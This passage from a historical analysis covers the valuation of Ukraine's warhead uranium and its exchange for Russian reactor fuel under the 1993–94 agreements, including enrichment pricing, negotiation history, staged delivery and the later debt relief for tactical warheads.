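of which 8.98 kg ends up as tails. The enrichment work comes from a standard formula:

SWU = product mass × V(product) + tails mass × V(tails) − feed mass × V(feed)

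V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x)), where x is the fraction of uranium-235. It rises steeply as x approaches 0 or 1, because separation becomes harder as a mixture becomes purer. For one kilogram of 4.4% LEU, the three terms give 2.81 + 51.80 − 48.57, or about 6.04 SWU.

Leaving more uranium-235 in the tails reduces the separative work needed but uses more natural uranium, so a plant operator can use more of one and less of the other as prices change. An SWU figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much uranium-235 is left in the tails.

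### The HEU purchase agreement

The *Russian-U.S. agreement concerning the disposition of highly enriched uranium* (1993) did not set a price. William Burns and Viktor Mikhailov, who signed it for the United States and Russia, left the price to a later contract between the two countries' agents. The agreement covered 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium with an average enrichment of at least 90%. Russia was to convert at least 10 tonnes a year for the first five years and at least 30 tonnes a year after that.

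The agents were the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), then a new government company, and Tenex, the export company of Russia's atomic energy ministry. They had settled the contract by May 1993, with the price of enrichment resolved last. Timbie gives it as $82.10 per SWU. The physicist Oleg Bukharin worked through the economics later that year, and his *Weapons to Fuel* (1994) gives a price of $28.50 per kilogram for the natural uranium and $780 per kilogram for the 4.4% LEU as a whole. These figures agree: for each kilogram of LEU, 6.04 SWU at $82.10 is $496 and 9.98 kg of natural uranium at $28.50 is $284, for a total of $780.

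Enrichment thus accounted for nearly two-thirds of the price and natural uranium for the rest. Each kilogram of HEU yielded 30.5 kg of LEU, which at $780 per kilogram was worth about $23,800. At that rate, 500 tonnes of HEU was worth about $12 billion, the figure that American officials and Bukharin both used. Timbie's figure of $7.5 billion for the same 500 tonnes covers only the enrichment.

The difference mattered to Russia because USEC paid for the two parts on different terms. It paid promptly for the enrichment, but owed nothing for the natural uranium until it used or sold that uranium. US trade restrictions, which resulted from a dumping complaint by American uranium producers and enrichment workers, prevented USEC from selling it. When deliveries began in 1995, the uranium accumulated, and Russia received about two-thirds of the value of what it shipped. The two governments didn't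 reach a lasting solution until March 1999, and it included a $325 million purchase by the US Department of Energy. The contract price was $780, but the cash Russia could count on in the first years was closer to $496.

The contract price for enrichment, $82.10 per SWU, was below the market price, which Bukharin put at around $100, but above USEC's own production cost of $60 to $75. Natural uranium sold for $31.75 per kilogram in the United States, where restrictions kept most former Soviet uranium out, and $24.75 elsewhere. Some people at USEC complained that the $82.10 included a "political premium", but Bukharin thought the premium might not exist, since calculations of American enrichment costs were notoriously obscure. The contract price was about midway between what an optimist and a pessimist would have offered.

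The American government completed the contract text in May 1993 but did not let USEC sign until the dispute over Ukraine's warheads was resolved. The companies signed on 14 January 1994, the same day the three presidents signed the Trilateral Statement. The delay gave Ukraine bargaining power, because Russia could not start earning its $12 billion until Ukraine's much smaller claim was settled.

### The value of Ukraine's share

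At the contract price, the 100 tonnes of LEU in the annex were worth $78 million, or $390,000 for each of the 200 warheads. If the same rate applied to all 1,944 strategic warheads that Pifer reports, Ukraine was due 972 tonnes of LEU, worth about $760 million. That much LEU corresponds to roughly 32 tonnes of HEU, about 6% of the HEU Russia was selling to the United States.

Different price assumptions change the total by about a fifth either way. Bukharin's lowest figures for enrichment and uranium ($60 and $24.75) give about $590 million. His market price of $100 per SWU and the American uranium price of $31.75 give almost $900 million. Fuel of lower enrichment would also be worth less, because it takes less enrichment work and less natural uranium to make. At 3.6%, the 100 tonnes would have been worth about $60 million at the contract's unit prices. The extrapolation also assumes that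 the cruise missile warheads, which the annex did not mention, earned Ukraine as much fuel as those on the SS-19s and SS-24s.

These values are for uranium in the form of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants handle, before it is made into fuel. Finished fuel assemblies cost more, and the formula deducted the difference from Ukraine's share of the fuel.

The cost of the blendstock is a larger difficulty. By Timbie's figures, making enough to dilute one kilogram of HEU takes about 133 SWU of enrichment. At $82.10 per SWU, this would cost about $10,900 and reduce the net value of the HEU from $23,800 to less than $13,000 per kilogram. Ukraine's 32 tonnes would then have been worth about $410 million. That figure is probably too low, because Russia's real costs were lower. Bukharin put Russia's enrichment capacity at 13 million SWU a year, of which it exported no more than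 2 million, and described the Siberian plants as underemployed. With idle centrifuges and a large stock of depleted uranium, Russia could make blendstock for much less than the American price. Only Russia, which was making the deduction, knew how much less.

A dollar of Ukraine's compensation was worth considerably more than a dollar of Russia's, because Ukraine was to receive it sooner. Russia would receive its $12 billion over 20 years, which made it worth a little under $7 billion at the start, at a discount rate of 5%. Ukraine was to receive its fuel as the warheads left, and under the confidential letters the last warheads were to leave by June 1996.

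### The American offer of July 1993

The draft agreement of July 1993 is the clearest official valuation of Ukraine's uranium. The American side gave it to the Russians, along with a paper on the HEU, when Strobe Talbott, the American ambassador-at-large for the former Soviet states, hosted Georgiy Mamedov, the Russian deputy foreign minister. Under the draft, the United States would have bought the uranium itself, in addition to the 500 tonnes from Russia. For each kilogram of HEU, Ukraine could have chosen either $15,127 or 19 kg of LEU enriched to 4.4%. Russia would have received $15,000 per warhead for dismantling, deducted from Ukraine's payment if Ukraine took cash.

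The offer to Ukraine of $15,127 per kilogram matched the prompt payment to Russia for enrichment but included nothing for the natural uranium. At $82.10 per SWU, it would pay for 184 SWU, the enrichment work in 30.5 kg of LEU. The American paper was therefore only partly right to call it "precisely the same amount" that Russia would get under its own contract, which the paper put at approximately $12 billion for 500 tonnes, or $24,000 per kilogram.

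The figure of 19 kg follows from this. At $780 per kilogram, 19 kg of LEU cost $14,820, about as much as the cash alternative. Ukraine would have received less than two-thirds of the LEU that a kilogram of HEU could make. The discount was not necessarily unfair, since the United States would have collected the HEU from Russia and paid for diluting it. Still, a Ukrainian negotiator who knew only the $12 billion headline figure could reasonably have wondered why Ukraine would receive $9,000 less per kilogram of HEU.

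If Russia and Ukraine later also used a ratio of 19 to 1, the annex's 500 kg of LEU would represent 26 kg of HEU per warhead instead of 16 kg. No public document confirms that they did, and the answer depends heavily on this ratio, which the presidents did not publish. The dollar value of the fuel would be the same either way, but the share of the uranium's full value that Ukraine received would change.

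The draft also covered materials that the final agreement left out. Ukraine would have got back the beryllium, lithium deuteride, and natural and depleted uranium from the warheads, if they were safe to handle. Russia would have stored the plutonium until the three countries decided what to do with it. Ukraine would have paid up to $1,000 per kilogram per year for the storage and kept any proceeds. Since nobody was buying weapons plutonium, the proceeds had little chance of exceeding the storage costs, so leaving the plutonium out in January 1994 probably saved Ukraine money.

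American officials reported that the Russians reacted fairly well once they understood the plan. The Russians still worried that paying Ukraine for the HEU would imply that Ukraine owned it. The version the presidents signed avoided this by having Russia supply the fuel, while American money served only as an advance to Russia.

Timbie puts the American advances at $160 million and describes the fuel they financed as compensation for 1,900 strategic warheads. The advances were working capital to start fuel production, which Russia repaid by delivering LEU to the United States, and not the price of the uranium. Per warhead, they come to only $84,000, which would buy about 3.5 kg of HEU at the contract price and is hard to reconcile with 500 kg of LEU.

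### From $2.8 billion to $250 billion

Ukrainian claims were higher. One estimate valued the uranium and plutonium in the missiles at about $2.8 billion. At the contract price, that would buy 118 tonnes of HEU, or about 60 kg per strategic warhead, nearly four times what the annex suggests. The estimate is more plausible if it also covered the tactical warheads, which would lower the average to about 26 kg per warhead, or if it assigned a substantial value to the plutonium, which nobody could sell. Russia eventually conceded a debt write-off of $400 million to $520 million for the tactical warheads.

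Ukrainian politicians have since given much larger figures. In The Ukrainian Week's *Yuriy Kostenko* (2024), an interview for the thirtieth anniversary of the Budapest Memorandum, Kostenko said that research had valued the weapons at over $100 billion "by the most conservative estimates", at a time when Ukraine's annual budget was about $10 billion. He did not itemise the figure, but it cannot be the value of the uranium as fuel. At the contract price, $100 billion would buy about 4,200 tonnes of HEU, while Timbie cites assessments that the Soviet Union produced only 1,000 to 1,300 tonnes for weapons in total. All of that would have been worth $24 to 31 billion, and most of it was in Russia.

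Kravchuk went further. In a television interview reported by the news agency UNIAN, he put the compensation due for Ukraine's disarmament at about $250 billion, "if one counts everything". He included the tactical weapons and the Backfire bombers, aircraft that had no bearing on the uranium. This was a striking assessment from someone who had signed the Trilateral Statement, but he was estimating the value of the whole arsenal and did not dispute the price of HEU.

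Other estimates start from what weapons cost to make. The Kyiv Post assumed $2 million for each tactical warhead, based on the cost of similar Cold War systems. With 600 to 2,400 warheads, this gives $1.2 billion to $4.8 billion, and the newspaper settled on about $3 billion at 1994 values. This method is better suited to estimating the cost of replacing a warhead than its sale value, because the only lawful customer wants reactor fuel, and the warhead's electronics, explosives and precision engineering are worth nothing to a power station.

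Production costs were enormous. In *Additional Information on Possible Consequences of Alternative Approaches to Ukraine's Nuclear Policy*, Zlenko (1993) told the Rada's leadership in February 1993 that the United States had spent about $100 billion on the initial stage of its nuclear missile complex, and that the Soviet Union had spent 1 trillion rubles between 1943 and 1963, even with widespread use of prison labour. The American figure is the same as Kostenko's minimum, but nothing shows that he derived his figure from it.

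Zlenko was warning the Rada what a Ukrainian nuclear programme might cost, given that the country had only about a third of the necessary components, not asking anyone to repay these sums. Someone claiming compensation could cite high production costs to show how much Ukrainians had given up for the arsenal, while a finance minister could treat the same costs as a reason not to keep it. They have little bearing on the uranium's selling price, since the money had already been spent and a utility pays the same for LEU however much its producer overspent.

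A better argument for paying more than fuel value is Kostenko's belief that Russia reused the uranium and plutonium from Ukraine's tactical warheads in new weapons. If so, Russia gained military material for the price of fuel, but he offered no evidence for this reuse in the interview. Even if some components did go into new warheads, Russia had already decided that 500 tonnes of its HEU were more than its forces needed, so another 32 tonnes can have added little to its military strength. The warheads had mainly bargaining value, because Moscow's main interest was in removing them from Ukraine.

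Kostenko's own strategy aimed to increase bargaining value. According to Berfrois' *When Ukraine Went Denuclear*, a review of his book on the disarmament, he wanted Ukraine to open the talks by declaring itself a nuclear power in law and in fact. It would then have disarmed over a long period in exchange for security and economic guarantees, and would have had a stronger claim to the profits and fuel rods from the recycled material. This could have raised the price, but it could also have brought on the sanctions that Zlenko described to the Rada. If Washington had punished Ukraine instead of negotiating, the bargaining value would have dropped sharply.

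Zlenko cited an estimate of $2.2 billion, at American prices, for a full programme to eliminate Ukraine's nuclear missile complex, including housing and retraining. Kostenko recalled an American estimate of $6 billion. Both figures are several times the fuel value of the strategic warheads, so the uranium's value could not have covered the full cost of disarmament, even with no deductions.

### Secrecy and the visit to the dismantling plant

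To check a Russian offer, Ukraine needed to know how many warheads there were, how much HEU each type contained and how highly enriched it was. Russia knew all this and treated it as secret. Kostenko, who chaired the Rada's working commission on the subject, says that even the exact number of warheads was known only to the Soviet General Staff. His commission sometimes found Western sources more accurate than Ukraine's defence ministry.

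In November 1992, two months before the formal talks began, Russia let Kostenko visit a plant where it was dismantling tactical warheads from Ukraine. He says he was the only Ukrainian official allowed to visit, and that Russia agreed because the Rada's vote on START I would depend on his commission. The journey from Yekaterinburg through the taiga took nearly a day. Of the four Russian dismantling plants Bukharin lists, the one at Nizhnyaya Tura fits best, although Kostenko places the plant near the Arctic Circle and Nizhnyaya Tura is far south of it.

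At the plant he learned the weights of the tactical warheads, which he considered crucial for calculating how much Russia owed. He also saw that the workers were destroying only the casings. When he asked about the uranium and plutonium parts, his hosts said the components went to a factory that made fuel rods. He asked what happened to them there, and the security officers accompanying him said this was a state secret and that they did not know themselves.

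The Ukrainian Week published this account 32 years after the visit, when Kostenko had become a severe critic of the deal, so the details need some caution. The warhead weights he says he learned would have helped only a little. A warhead also contains explosives, electronics, structural parts and sometimes plutonium, so its total weight sets only an upper limit on the uranium. His weights were also for tactical warheads, while the first offers of payment were for strategic ones. Without the mass and enrichment of the HEU, he could not have used the blending formula.

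Ukraine could hardly have opened a warhead to measure the HEU itself, because doing so would have been dangerous and would have looked like the first step towards an independent weapons programme. Russia could therefore state figures for the HEU and for its own costs with little risk that anyone in Kyiv could prove either wrong. There is no evidence that it cheated. But a seller who cannot measure what it is selling tends either to distrust a fair price or to accept a poor one, and the Rada's complaints about the deal suggest considerable distrust.

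The United States was in a much stronger position as a buyer. Its experts could visit the Russian plants that processed the HEU, check enrichment with portable instruments and keep copies of the accounting records. At two of the plants, they eventually installed equipment on the outside of the pipes to continuously measure the flow and enrichment of the HEU, the blendstock and the product. Ukraine's representatives had the right to monitor the dismantling of the warheads, but the annex gave them no right to measure the uranium that came out.

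The July 1993 draft would have given Ukraine some protection, because the United States would have received the HEU and could have weighed it. But the cash payment to Ukraine was due within seven days of a warhead's arrival at the dismantling plant, quite possibly before anyone had removed the uranium, so the amount would at first have depended on a Russian declaration. The annex avoided this problem by matching a quantity of fuel to a number of warheads. Both governments could count warheads and weigh fuel assemblies, and Russia did not have to reveal what any single weapon contained.

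## Payment in reactor fuel, exchanged for warheads in stages

Russia and Ukraine took a year to agree on exchanging a set number of warheads for a set weight of reactor fuel. In early 1993 the US government was still suggesting that Russia cancel Ukrainian gas debt instead.

### Gas debt or reactor fuel

The Americans proposed that Russia write off some or all of the debt in return for the uranium in the strategic warheads. Pifer recalls that the Russians disliked the idea. They preferred, without much enthusiasm, to supply fuel rods for Ukraine's reactors, and the Americans pressed them to include this in the package.

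Russia preferred to supply fuel rather than cancel Ukraine's gas debt, although cancelling a debt it was unlikely to collect would have cost it little. The debt was useful to Moscow in other negotiations, such as those over the Black Sea Fleet. The uranium for the fuel could also come from the warheads themselves, so Russia would have to pay only for processing. Fuel was probably the better payment for Ukraine too, because cancelling its gas debt would not have supplied its power stations with fuel.

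On 15 January 1993, Yeltsin and Kravchuk told their governments to negotiate over the warheads, including processing their contents into fuel for Ukrainian power stations. Dubinin writes that he decided to open with the most Russia could offer because haggling over nuclear weapons seemed inappropriate to him. This left him little room to improve the offer when Ukraine did not accept it. At Irpin, Ukrainian specialists said that they lacked the data to compare the possible forms of payment and did not want to miscalculate. They flew to Moscow on 16 February and collected the Russian documents, but asked to study them in Kyiv before working on a text. Dubinin says he was understanding about this. His memoir presents the Ukrainian side as generally evasive, but Ukraine had good reason to be slow because it could not check the quantities.

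Washington had made the HEU purchase agreement depend on fair compensation for Ukraine, which gave Russia a commercial reason to keep trying. American officials also worked on the compensation terms. The National Security Archive's *Ukraine Chronology*, an American government list of events, records a draft joint statement by the three countries that included a method of compensating Ukraine for the HEU. Washington gave the draft only to Russia, which would have to supply the compensation.

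### The formula of August 1993

In early August the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, met Kuchma in Moscow and arranged for Dubinin to go to Kyiv. Viktor Mikhailov, whose atomic energy ministry would have to make the fuel, went with Dubinin. Valeriy Shmarov, a deputy prime minister whom both Russian and American officials found practical, replaced Kostenko as Ukraine's chief negotiator. The talks opened on 13 August, and by the end of the second day the delegations had settled everything except the timetable for removing the warheads.

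Russia would dismantle the strategic warheads and return fuel assemblies containing an equivalent amount of LEU, minus the cost of converting the uranium and making the fuel. Dubinin adds that Russia was to recover its costs by selling a share of the uranium from the Ukrainian warheads. Put as a formula, this comes to:

LEU for Ukraine = LEU obtainable from the warheads − (Russia's costs ÷ price of LEU)

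Ukraine would not have to pay any cash, but it would probably bear the risk of a fall in uranium prices. If a batch of warheads yielded 100 tonnes of LEU and processing it cost Russia $20 million, Russia would need to keep about 26 tonnes to cover its costs at a price of $780 per kilogram. If the price fell by a fifth, Russia would need to keep 32 tonnes, and Ukraine would receive 6 tonnes less for the same warheads.

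Dubinin took the drafts straight to London, where American, Russian and Ukrainian diplomats were holding their first three-way meeting. By his account, the news surprised Talbott and did not seem to please him, but the American experts read the texts and found nothing to add. The Ukrainians wanted to add payment for the tactical warheads. According to Pifer, American officials thought the August terms were sound and were still willing to let Moscow and Kyiv finish the work themselves.

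### Massandra

At Massandra on 3 September, Yeltsin and Kravchuk confirmed the August drafts and added the missing timetable, under which all the warheads would leave Ukraine within two years of the Rada ratifying START I and the Lisbon Protocol. *Nuclear Developments* (1994), a digest of press reports in The Nonproliferation Review, summarises the deal as 1,800 warheads for reactor fuel and relief from a $2.5 billion debt. This summary conflates two bargains. According to Pifer, the debt relief was for Ukraine's share of the Black Sea Fleet, and only the fuel was for the warheads.

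The agreement on the warheads failed over the word "all", which Kravchuk's foreign policy adviser, Anton Buteyko, reportedly deleted from the text on transferring the weapons. Russian and Ukrainian officials disagree about whether he did so before or after the delegations initialled the document. *Nuclear Developments* describes a handwritten amendment that excluded the SS-24s, the modern missiles that some in Kyiv hoped to keep. Ukraine said the amendment was there at the signing, but Russia said it was added later. Russia annulled the agreement within three weeks. In Kyiv, critics in the Rada and elsewhere meanwhile attacked Kravchuk for giving up too much for too little.

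Dubinin and other Russian officials continued to believe that the two countries would have reached a settlement without American help. Ukrainian officials disagreed, and later events support their view. On 5 October a railway car carrying two warheads stopped at the Russian–Ukrainian border and stayed there for three weeks. Ukraine sought an assurance that Russia would pay for the nuclear material, while Russia accused Ukraine of violating the Massandra agreement. The two governments had a formula for how much fuel Ukraine should receive per warhead, but they didn't trust each other enough to complete the delivery.

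### The road to Washington

After Massandra, the Americans concluded that they had to broker the deal. That autumn, Under Secretary of State Lynn Davis discussed compensation for the HEU with Mamedov. In mid-December, Vice President Al Gore visited Moscow, where Chernomyrdin complained that Kyiv was telling the Russians one thing and the Americans another. Talbott suggested that he and Mamedov go to Kyiv together so that both would hear the same answers. They flew there on an American military aircraft, and Mamedov was the entire Russian delegation.

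Shmarov told the Los Angeles Times (1994) in an interview on 31 December that Ukraine was ready to send warheads to Russia as quickly as Russia could compensate it with reactor fuel. The three governments adopted this principle two weeks later, which meant that neither Russia nor Ukraine had to complete its side of the bargain on trust.

The delegations met in Washington on 3 and 4 January 1994 and worked from American drafts of the statement and annex. Russia's atomic energy ministry would have to start making fuel almost immediately and did not have the money, so the United States offered an advance. By the end of the second day, the delegations had not settled the date for the last warhead or payment for the tactical warheads, and American officials proposed dealing with both in the presidential letters. Kravchuk was having second thoughts when Clinton stopped in Kyiv on 12 January, and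 in Moscow the next evening Yeltsin wanted to reopen parts of the text, but Clinton persuaded both to go ahead.

The statement the presidents signed on 14 January provided for "simultaneous actions" to transfer the warheads and deliver the fuel. This helped Kravchuk at home. In *Letter of President L. Kravchuk to Speaker of the Verkhovna Rada*, Kravchuk (1994) listed "simultaneous compensation" among the terms that met the Rada's November demands, and asked the deputies to drop their reservations about the Lisbon Protocol and the NPT.

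### The annex clause by clause

The annex to the *January 14 Trilateral Statement*, about a page long, opens with a trial exchange. Within ten months, by mid-November 1994, Russia was to supply fuel assemblies containing 100 tonnes of LEU, and Ukraine was to send Russia at least 200 warheads from its SS-19 and SS-24 missiles.

The public minimum was only 20 warheads a month, but Ukraine had to send an average of 72 a month to remove all 1,944 strategic warheads between March 1994 and the end of May 1996. The low minimum suited Kravchuk, who had promised in his confidential letter to finish by 1 June 1996 and did not want the Rada to know how fast the weapons would leave.

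Ukrainian representatives were to monitor the dismantling of "these warheads", which strictly meant only the first batch. At talks in February 1994, Russia agreed to let Ukrainian experts monitor the elimination of all the strategic warheads. The experts could confirm that Russia was dismantling them and would not reuse them, which had been Kravchuk's main concern when he halted the tactical shipments in 1992. Pifer reports that the Russian military saw this access as an almost unprecedented concession. Russian experts were especially unwilling to discuss their dismantling methods in front of Americans, which gave Moscow a reason to settle the details with Kyiv alone.

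The American advance to Russia was $60 million, about three-quarters of the value of the first 100 tonnes of LEU at the contract price. Russia could spend it on transporting and dismantling strategic warheads as well as on producing fuel. The United States was to deduct the advance from what it owed Russia under the HEU purchase agreement, so Russia bore the cost in the end. The United States took the risk that Russia would not deliver and gave up the use of its money in the meantime, which at 5% interest would have cost it $3 million a year. The first delivery was due within 60 days of signing the contract but came only in 1995. Timbie's figure of $160 million for all the American advances implies that the United States later lent another $100 million or so on similar terms.

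The advance gave Russia no reason to reduce the deduction from Ukraine's fuel, because Russia would still have to cover its own costs after repaying the United States. But without the advance, Russia's atomic energy ministry might have waited for money before making any fuel, which would have given Ukraine a good excuse to hold back its warheads. The advance cost the United States a few million dollars in interest and removed the most likely cause of an early breakdown.

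After the trial exchange, Ukraine was to send all its remaining warheads to Russia "in the shortest possible time", and Russia was to supply fuel over the same period. The annex gives no total for this fuel. Ukraine also had to remove the warheads from all its SS-24s within ten months. These missiles carried 460 warheads, but Ukraine had to send only 200 to Russia in that time. At least 260 could remain in Ukrainian bunkers, where they would pose no immediate threat to the United States but would still be useful to Kyiv as security for payment.

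Russia would continue to service the warheads while they were in Ukraine, under agreements the two countries had reached in 1993. In the last clause of the annex, the United States and Russia promised to promote an agreement placing all of Ukraine's nuclear activities under safeguards, so that the fuel could cross the border legally. Safeguards are the inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that a country is not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. In October 1993 Russian officials had warned that a grace period for supplying fuel to Ukraine, which had not yet joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), would run out at the end of the year. The IAEA was then discussing a special inspection agreement with Ukraine. *Nuclear Developments* reports that many Western experts objected, because Ukraine would receive a benefit of NPT membership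 before joining and have less reason to join. The United States supported the agreement as a way to build confidence. Fuel began to arrive eight months before Ukraine joined the treaty, so Russia evidently did not insist that it join first.

### One large swap or many small ones

In October 1993, neither country wanted to be the one that had delivered and was still waiting. The annex could not make them trust each other, but dividing the exchange into stages reduced how much trust they needed. Take the first 200 warheads and 100 tonnes of LEU, which were worth $78 million at the contract price, and compare a single swap with ten equal ones:

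| | Ukraine sends warheads first and Russia supplies nothing | Russia supplies fuel first and Ukraine sends nothing |
|---|---|---|
| One swap of 200 warheads for 100 tonnes | Ukraine has lost 200 warheads and $78 million worth of LEU | Russia has lost 100 tonnes of LEU, and all 200 warheads are still in Ukraine |
| Ten swaps of 20 warheads for 10 tonnes | Ukraine has lost 20 warheads and $7.8 million worth of LEU, and stops | Russia has lost 10 tonnes of LEU, and stops |

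Dividing the exchange into ten stages cuts the possible loss at any one point by nine-tenths and makes cheating less attractive. Suppose that Russia pays 10 tonnes of fuel for each batch of 20 warheads and values the batch at 20 tonnes, so that it gains the equivalent of 10 tonnes from every completed swap. If it takes the first batch and does not pay, it saves 10 tonnes but forgoes gains of 90 tonnes from the nine remaining swaps. If it defaults on the ninth batch instead, the saving and the loss are equal. If it defaults on the tenth, it saves 10 tonnes and loses nothing, because Ukraine has no more warheads to withhold.

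In game theory, this weakness at the end can undo the whole arrangement. If Ukraine expects Russia not to pay for the last batch, Ukraine will not send that batch. Russia then has nothing to gain by paying for the batch before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier one. Real governments seldom reason this way, partly because they have other business with each other. Russia had a reason to pay even for the last warheads, because it wanted START I to enter into force and did not want to endanger its uranium sales to the United States. But the link between those sales and Ukraine's compensation was an American policy, and no clause of the annex allowed the United States to withhold money if Russia stopped delivering fuel.

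Staging also gave Ukraine some protection for promises unrelated to fuel. Even at the average rate of 72 a month, only about a third of the warheads would have left by December 1994, when Ukraine received its security assurances. If it had sent them all in one shipment in the spring, it would have had much less to bargain with while diplomats drafted the Budapest Memorandum.

### The delivery record

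Russian and Ukrainian delegations met in Kyiv on 11 and 12 February 1994 and agreed on schedules with monthly figures for both warheads and fuel. American officials had expected to spend months helping them reach agreement. On 10 May, the prime ministers signed an agreement putting the arrangements into effect, though shipments of both warheads and fuel had already begun.

Ukraine sent the first warheads before it received any fuel. The Independent's *Ukrainian nuclear warheads arrive* (1994) reported that a train reached Russia on the weekend of 5 and 6 March, and Russian officials told the American embassy that 60 warheads had arrived during the month. Ukraine complained that Russia was slow to start sending fuel, and confirmed only in April that it had begun to receive some. If the annex's ratio of half a tonne of LEU per warhead applied, Ukraine had in effect lent Russia 30 tonnes of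 fuel, worth about $23 million, for a few weeks. The amount at risk was small enough for Ukraine to continue the exchange despite the delay.

The first fuel went to Chernobyl. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Fuels Chernobyl*, a Russian spokesman announced that a train was carrying 120 assemblies to the plant. An assembly for a Chernobyl-type reactor holds roughly 115 kg of uranium, so the train carried about 14 tonnes, less than half of what Ukraine should have received for 60 warheads. Chernobyl's reactors also used uranium enriched to a little over 2%, compared with the 4.4% LEU that American negotiators had in mind for Ukraine's newer reactors. At the contract's unit prices, the Chernobyl fuel was worth less than half as much per tonne. The annex specified only the weight of the LEU, so unless the February schedules corrected for enrichment, Russia could have met part of its obligation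 with cheaper fuel.

Shipments continued for two years with short delays and some complaints from both sides, but Pifer recalls no serious interruption. The two governments kept to the schedules even while quarrelling over Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet. In May 1996 a dispute over debt relief for the tactical warheads threatened to stop the last transfers, but the governments resolved it in time. The last two trains left Ukraine on 31 May, a day before the secret deadline. Dubinin counts almost 100 trains in all, including those that carried the tactical warheads in 1992.

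On 1 June Russia still owed Ukraine fuel. A White House fact sheet of that date, reproduced with *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex* (1994), describes fuel rods as "being delivered according to a schedule". Under the annex, fuel and warheads were to move over the same period, but Ukraine had now handed over all the warheads and was waiting for the rest of its payment. Staging was meant to prevent this, and Ukraine could no longer withhold warhead shipments to press for the remaining fuel.

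Russia does seem to have continued to pay. But Ukraine needed more than fuel from Russia after 1996. Staging the exchange could not protect the security assurances, because Russia had to honour them indefinitely, while Ukraine could send its warheads only once. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine had no warheads left to withhold. The deal also did not fix the price or guarantee the supply of reactor fuel after the exchange ended.

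### How much fuel Ukraine received

Neither Pifer nor the White House fact sheet gives the total amount of fuel. If Russia supplied half a tonne of LEU for every strategic warhead, the rate in the annex, it supplied about 970 tonnes.

Ukraine's needs are easier to estimate. The VVER-1000, the large reactor Ukraine mainly used, takes 20 to 25 tonnes of enriched uranium a year. Bellona (1997), a Norwegian environmental foundation, counted 13 reactors of the VVER family and one Chernobyl-type reactor in operation in August 1997. Two of the 13 were smaller models, so the 14 reactors together would have used roughly 300 tonnes a year. Bellona put the annual cost of their fuel at about $300 million, which works out to about $1,000 per kilogram. That is plausible for finished fuel assemblies made from LEU worth $780 per kilogram.

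By this estimate, the first 100 tonnes covered about 40% of what the reactors used in ten months, and the full compensation equalled a little over three years' supply. Bellona reported that the exchange had ended by August 1997 and that Ukraine would have to pay for its fuel from then on. The reactors would have needed about 1,000 tonnes between April 1994 and August 1997, so the compensation may have covered nearly all the fuel Ukraine used in that time. The estimate is rough because it assumes the annex's ratio held for every later shipment, and fuel for Chernobyl would complicate the comparison.

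According to the National Security Archive's *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (2024), the fuel rods provided electricity in Ukraine "for the next decade". This is probably an overestimate. An assembly stays in a reactor for about three years, so fuel that arrived in 1997 could still have been producing power in 2000. For the fuel to last until 2004, Russia would have had to spread the deliveries over a longer period than Bellona describes, or Ukraine would have had to buy much of its fuel elsewhere and save the rest.

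### Advantages and drawbacks of being paid in fuel

Ukraine badly needed the fuel. In January 1994, the month of the Trilateral Statement, Russia stopped supplying Ukraine's nuclear power stations because Ukraine could not pay a bill of 48 billion roubles, roughly $30 million. Ukraine's nuclear power committee warned that without new fuel a third of the plants would have to close that year and the rest in 1995. The warning may have been partly meant to put pressure on Moscow and the Rada, but the shortage was real, and the deal gave Ukraine fuel to generate electricity in exchange for warheads it could not use.

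Fuel was also easy to check, because a power station's operators must know exactly which assemblies they have received and how enriched each one is to run a reactor safely. A payment fixed in tonnes kept its value while the rouble was depreciating quickly. And Russia could make fuel more easily than it could find several hundred million dollars, especially with an American advance.

The disadvantage of payment in fuel was that Ukraine already depended on Russia for it. Nobody else was supplying assemblies for Ukraine's reactors, and the deal gave Kyiv little reason to look for another supplier while the free fuel lasted. Once it ran out, Ukraine faced a bill of about $300 million a year. Mikhailov said during a visit in August 1997 that Russia would not stop deliveries even if Ukraine failed to pay. This was more generous than Russian policy had been in January 1994, but he or a later minister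 could withdraw the promise.

Each assembly also becomes radioactive waste after a few years, and Ukraine depended on Russia to handle that too. In October 1993 Russian officials said they would reprocess spent fuel from Ukraine's VVER-1000 reactors only if Ukraine agreed to buy its new fuel from them. By the end of that year, the Zaporizhzhia plant expected to run out of storage space in 1995 because Russia was refusing its spent fuel. An American company, Duke Engineering & Services, had by then signed a contract to develop dry storage there. Ukraine would have had the same problem with purchased fuel, but a valuation of the payment should still subtract something for storing the waste. The August formula does not seem to include such a deduction.

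The American draft of July 1993 would have let Ukraine choose between money and LEU. Cash would have given the government, which could not pay its gas bills, more freedom, but it would still have had to spend much of the money on Russian fuel assemblies to keep its reactors running. An alternative to Russian fuel took years to develop. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Ukraine and the United States signed an agreement on American-made fuel in June 2000, and in March 2002 Ukraine's energy minister announced that the country would begin loading it into one VVER-1000 the following year.

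## Debt relief for the tactical warheads

Ukraine could stop sending strategic warheads if Russia stopped supplying fuel. It had no such protection for the tactical warheads, because they had all reached Russia by May 1992, twenty months before the presidents signed the Trilateral Statement. Ukraine also wanted payment for the uranium in these warheads. Russia eventually agreed to cancel some of Ukraine's gas debt in return, but did not commit to a final sum until after the last strategic warheads had left Ukraine. That sum was less than half of what the two governments had discussed in 1994.

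### The withdrawal of 1992

Ukraine had until 1 July 1992 to give up the tactical weapons, and in February Kravchuk said half the warheads had left. Nationalist deputies in the Rada started to challenge the shipments. On 12 March Kravchuk halted them, two weeks after assuring Bush by telephone that Ukraine would meet the deadline. James Baker, the US secretary of state, hinted publicly that American aid to the former Soviet republics depended on their keeping their nuclear commitments. Within a month Ukraine had dropped its demand for international supervision of the dismantling and accepted monitoring by Ukrainians.

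Russia and Ukraine had now agreed on who would watch the dismantling, but not on whether Russia would pay for the uranium. The uranium had no obvious price at the time, because Russia and the United States did not conclude the HEU purchase agreement until nine months after the last tactical warhead left Ukraine.

Kravchuk seems not to have known how quickly the weapons were leaving. When a reporter in Washington asked him in early May about a claim from Moscow that they had all gone, he said about half had. The next day he said all had left except those of the Black Sea Fleet, whose ownership was in dispute. If Ukraine had started with 2,500, his first answer was wrong by more than a thousand warheads. Pifer suggests that either the defence ministry had not kept the president informed or Russia had removed the weapons without telling Ukrainian officials. Either way, Ukraine was poorly placed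 to calculate what it should be paid for them.

### Talbott's argument

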